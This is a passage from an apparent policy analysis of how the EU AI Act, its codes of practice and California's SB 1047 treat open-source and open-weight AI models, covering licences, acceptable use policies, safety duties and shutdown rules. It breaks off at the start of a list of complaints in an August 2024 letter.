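Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification, if the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. The ban applies to open-source releases because the exemption in Article 2(12) does not extend to systems under Article 5. The provider therefore has a duty at the time of release, even if it is a user who later misuses the system.

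The drafters took account of what an open-source developer can control. Under recital 12, the corrective measures a provider must take when users get around the safeguards depend on how it distributed the system, for example through "open-source releases". The words "significant technical modification" probably also protect a developer whose image generator produces this material only after someone else has retrained it.

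The Omnibus affected the exemption mainly by postponing the high-risk duties, to December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as employment and policing, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 2(12) has applied since February 2025 and the model exemptions since August 2025. Until December 2027, a company that turns an open model into a recruitment tool will not have the duties that advocates said it would carry instead of the model's publisher.

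## What counts as open source in law

The AI Act's exemptions apply to work under a "free and open-source licence", which the Act explains only briefly. A developer whose model qualifies is exempt from two documentation duties and need not appoint a representative in the EU, so companies have a reason to use the term loosely. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, argues that the lack of a precise definition encourages companies to produce "openish" systems.

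The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024, and the European Commission published its interpretation of the Act in July 2025. Both require free access to the weights, but they differ on code, training data and whether a licence may forbid dangerous uses.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

OSI's older definition covers software and requires a developer to publish the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for changing the program. For ordinary software, that form is the text programmers write. A model has no obvious equivalent, because people write the training code but a computer works out the weights. Someone who wants to change a model might start from the weights, the code or the data. OSI began holding meetings on the question in June 2023, according to its timeline.

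Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition lists four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. A developer who wants to call a system open source must publish:

- the weights and other parameters, on terms that OSI approves;
- the complete code for processing the data, training the system and running it;
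- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

Data information includes a full description of the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It also lists any training data that is publicly available or for sale, and explains where to get it. The same test applies to a model or a set of weights, so weights alone cannot be open source under OSI's definition.

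The Open Source Initiative (OSI) does not require developers to release the training data itself. A hospital cannot publish the patient records behind a medical model, and All Things Open, an open-source conference and publisher, points out that EU copyright exceptions let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them. OSI's volunteers also judged that the code for training and data processing is more important than the data for modifying a model. OSI argues in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems trained only on open data.

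OSI's definition and its answers don't quite match on what training data a developer must share. The answers divide training data into four classes and say the developer "must" share the first, which is data that anyone may copy and pass on. The definition requires only a list of public data and where to find it. A developer could therefore meet the definition by publishing links, some of which will stop working.

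### Article 53(2) and the Commission's guidelines

Lawmakers had settled the wording of the Act before OSI finished its definition of open-source AI. Article 53(2) requires a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and requires the developer to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It does not mention training code or training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply the details.

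| Element | OSI's definition, 2024 | Article 53(2) of the AI Act | Commission's guidelines, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public, on OSI-approved terms | Public | Public, in a format that people can use and modify |
| Code | All code for data processing, training and running | No requirement; information on architecture and use | No requirement; information must cover abilities, limits and the tools for integration |
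| Training data | Full description, with sources for public and purchasable data | No requirement | No requirement |
| Freedom of use | Any purpose | Licence must allow use | Any purpose in general, but some safety limits may be acceptable |
| Earning money from the model | No test | No test in the article; recital 103 rules out monetised components | Detailed test |

The Act partly fills the gap by requiring a training-data summary for every general-purpose model, open or closed. *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, describes the official template, which covers types of content, sources, collection methods and, for material from the web, the crawler and the main domains it visited. This information would help a newspaper find out whether a developer had used its articles, but it would not enable a skilled person to rebuild the model, which is OSI's test.

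The guidelines are stricter about licences. The European Commission lists four kinds of clause that disqualify a model: those that limit it to research or non-commercial use, ban redistribution, require extra permission above a certain number of users, or require users to buy a separate licence for particular commercial uses. For safety or security reasons, developers may check who is downloading a model, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

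Paragraphs 80 and 84 are hard to reconcile on whether a licence may forbid dangerous uses. Under paragraph 80, a licence may limit use only to secure credit for the author and the same or comparable terms for later copies. Paragraph 84 allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and objective. The wording of paragraph 80 allows no further exceptions, though paragraph 84 could be read as one. Recital 102 of the Act supports the stricter reading because it refers to users who can "freely" use a model. A developer who wants to forbid using a model in cyberattacks therefore can't be sure of keeping the exemption.

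Monetisation also covers more than charging a price. A developer loses the exemption if it gives a model free to academics but charges businesses, sells support that the model needs to work, or offers the model only on its own website for a fee or alongside advertising. Collecting users' personal data in return for access counts too, unless the data is used only for the model's security. Optional paid services, such as premium versions with extra features, do not count.

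The guidelines do not bind the courts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* that the Commission's AI Office had until then relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expected to continue them.

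OSI may have influenced the licence tests. It sent its letter about mislabelled models in April 2025, three months before the guidelines appeared, and the Commission then excluded the kinds of clause that OSI also rejects. But the Commission could have drawn much the same list from recital 102, and it also consulted companies, academics and civil society that spring. It did not adopt OSI's requirements on code and data that go beyond the Act.

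### Open-washing

Open-washing means calling a model open while restricting its use or withholding what people need to study it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) links the practice to attempts to influence policymakers, regulators and consumers. The AI Act gives companies another motive, because the label can now reduce their legal duties.

The main study of open-washing under the Act is *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University in the Netherlands. They examined more than 45 text and image generators and rated 14 features of each, including the weights, training data, code, scientific papers and licence, as open, partly open or closed according to what the developer had published. Many of the models were "open weight" at best, and many developers had disclosed little about their training and fine-tuning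 data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that openness has several parts and comes in degrees. If a law tests only one part, such as the licence, a company can qualify by opening that part and keeping the rest closed.

They also concluded that many developers withheld information to avoid scrutiny. The grades are weaker evidence for that, because they record what a developer published, not why it withheld the rest. A company might hide its training data because it fears a copyright lawsuit, even if it has no interest in the exemption.

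OSI's own trial of its definition, though smaller, supports the same conclusion. Volunteers found that five models or model families passed: EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, Google's T5, and LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder. Another three, BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon, would probably have passed with different licences or legal terms. Those that failed included Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok. Most of the passes came from research groups, while the failures came from companies with products to sell. OSI did not present the results as certifications, and the models were not a random sample, so the results can't be used to estimate how common open-washing is.

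More recently, some companies have moved to a more accurate label, "open weights", which Nvidia, Microsoft and others defended in their summer 2026 letter. The Open Source Initiative welcomed the attention but objected to stopping at open weights. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that people who have only the weights can run and fine-tune a model but cannot fully study it. The new label makes the public debate more honest, but it does not affect the exemption, because under Article 53(2) a company can qualify without using the words "open source" in its advertising.

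### The dispute among advocates

The Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) definition of open-source AI divided the people it was meant to unite. Maris, OSI's policy analyst, defended it on the organization's forum in 2025. Lawmakers had repeatedly asked Maris what open-source AI was, and they worried about a rule that required the full training data. Copyright differs between countries, and a developer might accidentally include one protected image in a dataset. If open source required a dataset that anyone could share, every model trained on that dataset could lose its open-source status and the exemption because of that image.

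According to Maris, a large technology company was proposing to lawmakers that open-source AI simply meant AI with open weights, which would avoid all the difficulties about data. In Maris's experience, OSI's definition was the only other legally workable one that lawmakers had heard. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy had estimated that a sound definition would take at least a decade, and Maris thought that one or two large companies would have settled the term's meaning by then. Maris also argued that describing a dataset as fully as OSI's definition requires is harder than publishing it, and knew of no system that met the definition while withholding its data.

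A forum member named Mark, almost certainly Mark Dingemanse, replied that the definition left "a lot of wiggle room". A developer could classify its data as private or as obtainable for a fee, then describe it in as little detail as it could defend. The phrase "sufficiently detailed" would not prevent this, because nobody had settled how much detail was enough.

Other critics objected on principle. FOSS Force (2025), a news site on free software, lists three main complaints: that the definition does not require open training data, that nobody should apply the term "open source" to AI at all, and that doing so would make the term meaningless. A year after the release, Amanda Brock, who leads the British industry group OpenUK, and Bruce Perens, who wrote OSI's original software definition, were still unconvinced. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network for organisations that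 manage their use of open source, describe the position of the Free Software Foundation, the American charity that began the free-software movement. The foundation would call an application "nonfree" if the developer withheld personal medical data used in training, but it accepts that using the application could be ethically excusable.

The same slides record the opposite complaint, that the definition is too strict. Developers have made thousands of derivatives of Llama without its training code, so the code can hardly be essential for modifying a model. This is a fair point about fine-tuning, but not about removing a category of data and retraining the model, or finding out why it behaves as it does.

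Maris was right that speed mattered, but OSI was already too late to affect the Act. The Act's open-source exemption is close to Meta's position on data, since Article 53(2) requires neither the dataset nor a description that would let anyone rebuild it. However, the Commission rejected licence limits of the kind Meta uses.

This also weakens both sides' evidence about minimal compliance. A company does not need to meet OSI's definition to get the exemption, so few companies have had reason to exploit the definition's loopholes. Maris reported that there had been no abuse, but that does not show how well the definition would work if a legal benefit depended on it. Dingemanse's worry would be much more serious if lawmakers wrote OSI's text into a statute unchanged.

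OSI has since reopened the question. At the 2025 All Things Open conference, its speakers presented recommendations towards an updated version of the definition, according to the programme for *12 Months After OSAID v.1*. In October 2026, OSI held the first of a series of meetings in Raleigh, North Carolina, on the definition's effects and future, as announced in its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

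### Four releases

The definitions lead to different results for four common kinds of release. In each case below, the model is a general-purpose one without systemic risk.

| Release | Does it meet OSI's definition? | Does it get the exemption under the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Research model with weights, data and code | Yes | Yes |
| Weights alone, under a permissive licence | No | Yes, with information on architecture and use |
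| Weights under a Llama-type licence | No | No |
| Free weights from a developer that also sells hosted access | Only if it publishes the code and data information | Yes, if paying is optional |

The public loses little when the exemption covers a research model released with its data and code, because the developer has already published most of what a regulator would want to read. Outsiders can also run experiments that would be impossible with the weights alone. For example, researchers added new information to OLMo's training data and studied how the model memorised and forgot it at successive stages of training. However, the developer may not have done any safety tests, and no definition of open source requires them.

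Many research models are too small for the exemption to matter. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. EleutherAI's largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 2 × 10^22 operations, or a fifth of the threshold. Advocates used the Pythia family in 2023 to show how the Act would burden researchers, but these models would probably have no general-purpose duties today, even without the exemption.

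Mistral released Mixtral's weights under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence that allows almost any use. Mixtral failed OSI's trial, but a release like it qualifies for the exemption if the developer adds the required information on architecture and use. Outsiders can test how such a model behaves and examine its internal workings, but they cannot check whether its training data contained the answers to a test it scored well on, or whether the developer filtered out instructions for making weapons.

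The exemption damages oversight most here, because the regulator loses the technical documentation and the public does not get the code and data that would make up for it. The exemption would fit its stated justification, transparency, much better if the developer had to publish its evaluation results in exchange.

Meta lets most people use its Llama models for free, even commercially, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. The licence also forbids a list of uses. The user cap alone disqualifies a model from the exemption under the guidelines, so the developer keeps all the duties that the exemption would have lifted.

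Regulators can therefore demand more information about a Llama-type model than about a permissively licensed one of the same ability. The cap keeps Meta's largest rivals from using the model. It is unrelated to how dangerous the model is, and its effect on safety duties is accidental. If Meta removed the cap but kept the ban on certain uses, the outcome would depend on how the conflict between paragraphs 80 and 84 was resolved. BLOOM, a model from an international research collaboration, raises the same question because its licence allows commercial use but forbids a list of harmful uses. Both licences fail OSI's definition, which requires that users be free to use the model for any purpose.

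Models with systemic risk get no open-source exemption, whatever their licence. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. If that model counts as having systemic risk, publishing it under even the most permissive licence would not relieve Meta of any duties.

A company may let anyone download its model and also run the model on its own servers for paying customers. inno3 warns that a developer may lose the exemption by offering hosting services or a paid programming interface. The guidelines are more lenient. Their example of disqualifying hosting is a model that the developer offers only on its own paid platform, and they explicitly allow optional paid services, so a company that also offers its model for download keeps the exemption.

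A developer with revenue and staff could write the documentation that a volunteer project might struggle to produce. The exemption can still release it from that work, because the Commission's test is whether users have to pay, regardless of the developer's resources.

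## Acceptable use rules and open models in the EU codes of practice

The Commission's guidelines left it unclear whether an open licence may forbid dangerous uses. The first drafts of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice would have required developers to forbid certain uses, but a licence that does so doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) definition. The drafters dropped the requirement for both open and closed models in March 2025.

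### What a code of practice does

The AI Act states its duties for general-purpose models broadly. Under Article 56, a code of practice sets out concrete steps for meeting them until the EU has formal technical standards. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission promises in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers who prove compliance another way. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have approved the Code as adequate for showing compliance, but following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer has obeyed the law.

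The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts, with no financial interest in the outcome, to write the Code. Companies, academics and civil-society groups commented, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. AI developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. One of the experts was Marietje Schaake, who as an MEP had proposed amendments that would have exempted software repositories from upload filters, but her working group on the Code dealt with company governance, not use policies.

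The final Code of 10 July 2025 has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

### The acceptable use policy in three drafts

An acceptable use policy is a developer's written list of the uses it forbids. The AI Act mentions such policies only in its annexes, which include "acceptable use policies applicable" among the contents of a model's documentation. On a natural reading, a developer without a policy has nothing to document under this item.

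The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) went further, requiring a "valid" policy to contain at least ten elements, including a list of forbidden actions, an explanation of how the developer monitors use, and the grounds for suspending users and closing their accounts. Companies building on the model had to confirm that they had read the policy and agreed to comply. The draft stated no exception for open-source models alongside these measures, although the Commission promised in its announcement that the Code would reflect the Act's exemptions.

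The Open Source Initiative applied in August 2024 to take part in drafting the Code. It calls the early requirements "impossible" for open-source developers, saying they would have had to choose between following the Code and being open source.

OSI's objection to the first draft was largely right. Someone who publishes a model's weights has no user accounts to close and cannot see how others use the model on their own computers. But "impossible" overstated the practical threat, because signing the code was voluntary and the code could not remove an exemption that the Act had granted. OSI's more realistic worry was that companies would avoid open models if they were unsure whether using them was lawful.

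The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, kept the ten elements but exempted open-source models covered by Article 53(2) from the documentation measures, unless the models carried systemic risk. OSI still reports seeing "no improvement" in this draft. One reason may be a new copyright measure that had no open-source exception and required every signatory with a generative model to prohibit copyright-infringing uses in its use policy, terms and conditions or "other equivalent documents".

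| Point | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use policy for closed models | Required, with ten elements | Required, with ten elements | Optional |
| Use policy for open models with systemic risk | Required | Required | Optional |
| Use policy for open models under Article 53(2) | Required; no exception stated | Not required | Not required |
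| Ban on copyright-infringing uses | No general ban; larger signatories encouraged to seek promises from business customers | Required for all generative models | Open-source developers excused, according to OSI |

After the second draft, OSI's objection to mandatory policies therefore applied to far fewer models, namely those with systemic risk and those that fell outside Article 53(2) for another reason, such as monetisation. Its objection to prohibited uses still held because of the copyright measure. A developer might have put that prohibition in a separate document and left the licence unchanged, but the draft did not make clear whether that would be enough.

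OSI and other organisations then wrote to the chairs. The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025 with a standard form for documenting a model. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) asks developers to link to their acceptable use policy "or indicate that none exists". In another field, developers give either the intended uses or the restricted ones, and may enter "N/A" if answering would be incompatible with the model's licence. The ten elements are gone from the form. The final transparency chapter kept the exemption for open models without systemic risk.

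### Who wanted the change, and who gained

OSI had asked for the change before the drafters made it, and the revised text fully matches OSI's position. Osborne, writing for the Linux Foundation's European branch, also credits "input from open source advocates". Both accounts come from the side that got the change it wanted, and OSI does not name the organisations that signed its letter.

Their lobbying explains less well why the change covered all models. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum asked whether policies were now optional for all models or only for open ones, and predicted that the large closed developers would be "extremely happy" if the change applied to all. Maris confirmed that it did and wrote that OSI "would have been happy" with an exemption for open-source systems alone.

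The change could plausibly have had other causes. The drafters were simplifying the whole Code, and in the same draft they dropped every performance indicator, the detailed tests the AI Office would have used to judge compliance. They may also have noticed that the Act only requires developers to document whatever policies apply. Closed developers had their own workshops and could have asked for the change, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

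The "N/A" option is the best evidence in the text of open-source influence. Developers using a standard open-source licence need a way to answer that their licence is incompatible, while a company selling access to a closed model has little need for one because it can write its own terms. The advocates probably won that option and the copyright exception, and probably contributed to making policies optional, but no drafter has publicly confirmed any of this. The chairs thanked participants for feedback that led to "substantial changes" but did not say whose feedback led to which changes.

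Closed developers gained freedom, but most that run a model for paying customers will probably keep their policies, because they want rules that let them close an abuser's account. But the earlier drafts required signatories to explain their monitoring and their grounds for cutting people off. A signatory can now publish a single vague sentence, or nothing, so companies building products on its model are no longer guaranteed to know those grounds in advance.

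Some civil-society groups thought the third draft had weakened the transparency requirements too much. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the four working groups, told the AI Office that the new requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". CAIDP objected that developers only had to publish contact details, through which others could ask for the documentation. Its criticism was about transparency as a whole, and the use policy was a small part of it.

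### What a use policy can do for a downloaded model

OSI also argued that use restrictions cannot be enforced on open models, since downstream users can remove or ignore them. Maris made the same argument on the forum, writing that policies make sense for AI offered as a service but are "pretty much unenforceable" when people run the model locally. The technical part of this argument is well founded. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also says that enforcing a policy depends on controlling access, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

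Suppose a fraudster downloads a model to write thousands of personalised scam messages. The developer's policy forbids fraud, but it achieves nothing in this case because the fraudster never reads it, the developer never learns of the scam, and fraud was already a crime.

An acceptable use policy is more useful when the user is honest but badly informed. If a clinic is considering a small model to sort urgent patients from routine ones, a clear warning that the developer never tested it for medical use could prevent a dangerous mistake. However, the warning would work just as well in the model's documentation, without any legal prohibition. The need to warn users is a reason to require developers to state a model's tested and intended uses, which open-source developers can do without restricting anyone.

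A stronger reason for having a policy is that it can help get models removed from a hub. If someone fine-tunes an image generator to undress real people in photographs and uploads the result, and the original licence forbids that use, the developer can tell the hub that the uploader has broken the terms. This gives the hub a simple reason to take the derivative model down. A hub with its own rule against such models does not need the developer's policy, so the policy matters more when the hub has no such rule or wants a complaint from someone with a legal interest before it acts. Removal does not affect copies on private computers, but it makes the model harder to find.

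A policy could also serve as evidence in court, for either side. If a company uses a model in a way that the licence forbids and somebody is hurt, the policy helps to show that the developer had warned the company. The developer might also have a claim against the company for breach of the licence, if the company can be found and has assets. But the policy also shows that the developer foresaw the misuse, and a claimant could ask why the developer did nothing more than forbid it.

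The Open Source Initiative's own complaint about Meta suggests that licence restrictions do affect some users. In a letter to the Commission, the OSI (2025) objected that Meta, besides setting a user cap in its Llama licence, forbade developers to train other AI systems with the models. Such terms could not hold back competitors if everyone ignored them. Established companies comply because they have lawyers and fear being sued. A ban on dangerous uses would influence the same companies, but they are seldom the main targets of safety rules.

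Maris argued more convincingly that it makes little sense to copy existing legal prohibitions into everyone's licence. This argument works well for fraud or copyright infringement, but it is weaker for uses that are dangerous yet lawful, or that are legal in only some countries.

The change reduced safety only slightly for open models, because documentation and the hubs' own rules can do most of what a policy can. But it also removed the requirement for hosted models, where developers can enforce a policy and where Maris agreed that policies make sense. The narrower exemption would have satisfied OSI and kept the requirement for hosted models.

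### What the Safety and Security chapter asks of open weights

The drafters expected to treat open models somewhat differently, and noted in the second and third drafts that commitments might need to take account of the "different tools" developers have once they have freely released a model's weights. The final chapter applies the same ten commitments to every model with systemic risk, but adjusts a few of them for open-weight models.

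| Subject | What a signatory commits to | Effect on an open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the model fully before release, and release it only if the risks are acceptable | Applies in full |
| Report to the AI Office | Explain the risks, tests and safeguards, normally by the time of release | Applies in full |
| Safeguards | Make them robust enough against attack, given how the developer distributes the model | Applies; anyone can fine-tune the weights |
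| Security of weights | Protect them against theft and leaks | Ends when the weights are public |
| Monitoring | Gather information on abilities, use and effects after release | Applies, with methods suited to public models |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | Applies |

The security duty is the clearest adjustment for open models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them. Until then, an open-weight developer has the same duties as a closed one. It must plan for insiders and for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. This is sensible even for a model the developer plans to release, because a leak during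 testing would make it available before anyone had judged whether it was safe to release.

A model is exempt from the security commitment altogether if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A model that only equals the best public one does not qualify. The reasoning is that thieves gain little by stealing a model worse than one they could download. The exemption mainly helps closed developers, since open developers no longer have to protect their weights after release anyway. Each time somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model, more closed models qualify. The text does not specify which capabilities count. A model could be worse than a public one at most tasks but better at finding software vulnerabilities, and exempting it would make a dangerous model easier to steal.

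This relief covers security only. A developer who wants to publish a model no more capable than existing public ones must still assess its risks, test it and send the AI Office a report.

Signatories have lighter duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", which they compare with an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences. It must also create no materially different danger and have no known difference in design or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. A signatory that meets these conditions for a risk can skip outside evaluation of that risk. If it meets them for every systemic risk, it can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

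Another developer's open model is not automatically a suitable reference, because the signatory needs all the information required for a full risk assessment and the weights alone do not provide it. A hosted model is also a doubtful reference for an open release with the same test scores. The chapter lists release strategy and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as sources of risk, and both change when the developer publishes the weights.

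The commitment on safeguards is probably the hardest for open-weight developers to meet. Signatories must make safeguards that withstand attacks, including fine-tuning that undoes a model's refusals, and an open-weight developer cannot rely on filters on its own servers. The chapter suggests removing harmful material from the training data, or initially withholding the weights and giving vetted users access through the developer's servers. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the signatory must not release the model. The chapter also lists withdrawal, recall and licence changes as possible responses, but for open weights these do not work on copies that people already have.

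Monitoring after release is lighter and more flexible. A signatory does not have to see what people type into a model running on their own computers. Suitable methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who find faults, and checking software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. The things to look for also include breaches of a model's use restrictions, so a developer with an acceptable use policy has one more source of information.

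Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model. Openness is an advantage here, because publishing the weights is one accepted way to provide that access. But publication may not meet the whole duty, because evaluators should also be able to study the version with the fewest safeguards, if the developer has one, and a developer might reasonably keep that version private.

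The duty to monitor lasts until the developer retires the model from the market. A developer could arguably end this duty by deleting the official download, even while thousands of copies remain in use. Incident reporting has a similar gap, because the deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer that hosts its own model may find evidence in its records, but a publisher of open weights usually depends on a victim, a journalist or the police to identify the model.

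### Which open-weight developers signed

By September 2026, the Commission had listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. They include Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Aleph Alpha, as well as Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, which publish the weights of some models and sell access to others. xAI, which has released weights for its Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

Meta, Nvidia, EleutherAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories. This hardly matters for EleutherAI, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models probably do not apply to its Pythia models. It matters more for companies with very capable models. If they place such models on the EU market, they still have to meet the Act's duties, but they have not accepted the Code's specific tests, deadlines and security measures, so the AI Office has to judge whatever other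 evidence they offer.

### The 2026 code on marking AI-generated content

A separate code covers how to disclose that content came from AI. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. Independent experts wrote this code too (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). It gives practical steps for complying with Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect, and deployers to label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026.

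The Act's open-source exemption does not cover Article 50, which requires AI-generated content to be marked, but the publisher of an open model has little control over marking. The program that runs an image generator often adds the mark after the model has made the picture, and anyone running the program on their own computer can delete that step.

According to GitHub, the code recognises the distinct nature of open-source development and treats it as enough for developers to tell downstream users about good practice in the documentation. Developers do not have to make marking a condition of the licence or check whether anyone does it. GitHub gave this description while campaigning with Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla for California to adopt the same approach, so it had a reason to present the European rule as simple and settled.

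These advocates were clearly pleased with the outcome, since they held it up as a model, but how much they influenced it is much less certain. GitHub does not say what they asked the drafters for or how earlier versions treated open models, so its statement cannot show that the text moved in their direction.

A company that builds a photo-editing service on an open model is the provider of its own system and has to mark the output. Instructions in the upstream developer's documentation can make this easier, but they will not influence a person who runs the model privately and wants to pass off a fake video as real.

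The advocates dismissed acceptable use policies as unenforceable but considered a notice sufficient, although a notice is just as easy to ignore. The main difference is that a notice leaves the licence unrestricted. This suggests that, in both codes, they were motivated more by protecting the freedom to use a model for any purpose than by doubts about enforcement.

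## Responsibility for modified models in California's frontier AI bills

Under the EU codes, an open-weight developer has few duties towards models that others have modified. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have imposed many more. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 to reduce the risk that very powerful AI models would help cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and models of similar ability. Open-source developers objected above all to the bill's rules on derivative models and "full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and neither set of rules appears in the two laws that followed, California's SB 53 and New York's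 RAISE Act.

### Derivative models and full shutdown

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, defined a derivative model as a modified or unmodified copy of another model, or a combination of a model with other software. Only a model trained entirely independently fell outside the definition. The bill placed almost no duties on people who made derivative models. Before release, the original developer had to set up reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from causing a catastrophe with the model or a derivative of it, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

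It makes sense to hold the original developer responsible for some modified copies of a model. Otherwise, a developer could release a dangerous model and escape responsibility for harm caused by any copy that someone else had slightly changed.

But the introduced text set no limit on how much a model could change and still count as a derivative. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and a laboratory abroad trains the model for another year on its own data until it is far more capable. A criminal then uses the new model to plan an attack. The new model is still a derivative of the company's model, although the company did not know about the extra training and could not have tested the result. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers could at least have tested the result.

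Full shutdown meant stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer within the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Developers had to be able to do this before they started training. The bill did not specify whose computers this covered. If it covered those of anyone who had a copy, no open-weight developer could comply, because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. If it covered only the developer's own computers, an open-weight developer could comply, but the shutdown would achieve little once the weights were public, because everyone else's copies would keep running.

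### From February to August

In April, the California Legislature revised the bill without changing either definition. On 5 June, two weeks after the Senate had passed the bill, Wiener added a limit to each. A model would stop being a derivative once somebody had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original. Full shutdown would no longer apply to models received under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated, terms that describe a standard public licence. Wiener also narrowed the bill to models whose training cost more than $100 million.

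The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) sets out another rewrite from later that month. A third rewrite followed on 15 August, and both houses passed the resulting bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Point | Introduced, February | Committee text, June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
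| Full shutdown | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | The covered model, and derivatives that the developer controls | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls |
| Fine-tuning that makes a new covered model | None | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that safeguards or the lack of dangerous abilities will prevent catastrophe | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
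| Fines before any harm | Yes, up to 10% of development cost, or 30% for repeat violations | Yes, on the same scale | Only if there is an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | No division; an existing agency and a nine-member board |

The June committee's reason for moving the shutdown duty away from the model itself was that a developer could build the switch into the hardware that trains or runs a model. Nobody would then have to download a model with a "kill switch" inside it. The final bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who rented enough power to train a covered model. The state would therefore still have had a way to stop modified copies of open models that ran on rented clusters of that size.

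The committee also found a loophole for developers. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, and derivatives were free of most duties, so a company could have copied its own model to another machine and claimed the copy was exempt. The committee's text made the developer responsible for both the model and its derivatives.

The committee doubted its own fine-tuning threshold. According to leaked figures that the committee thought were roughly right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance says that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of the original training data. The threshold, by contrast, was nearly a third of the computing power needed for a covered model. The committee wrote that a developer might be unable to guarantee a model's safety across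 such a wide range of changes.

The comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, since a model that answers in a new style is not necessarily more dangerous. But it shows a weakness in any threshold based on effort, such as computing power, which measures how much work each party did rather than which of them made the model dangerous. Someone could use very little computing power to train a harmless model on a small collection of dangerous laboratory notes, and the bill would still place the duties on the original developer.

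### The August letter and Anthropic's requests

On 8 August 2024, a week before the last major amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener. They supported parts of the bill, including a public computing cluster for researchers, and thanked Wiener's staff for listening. They had four main complaints:

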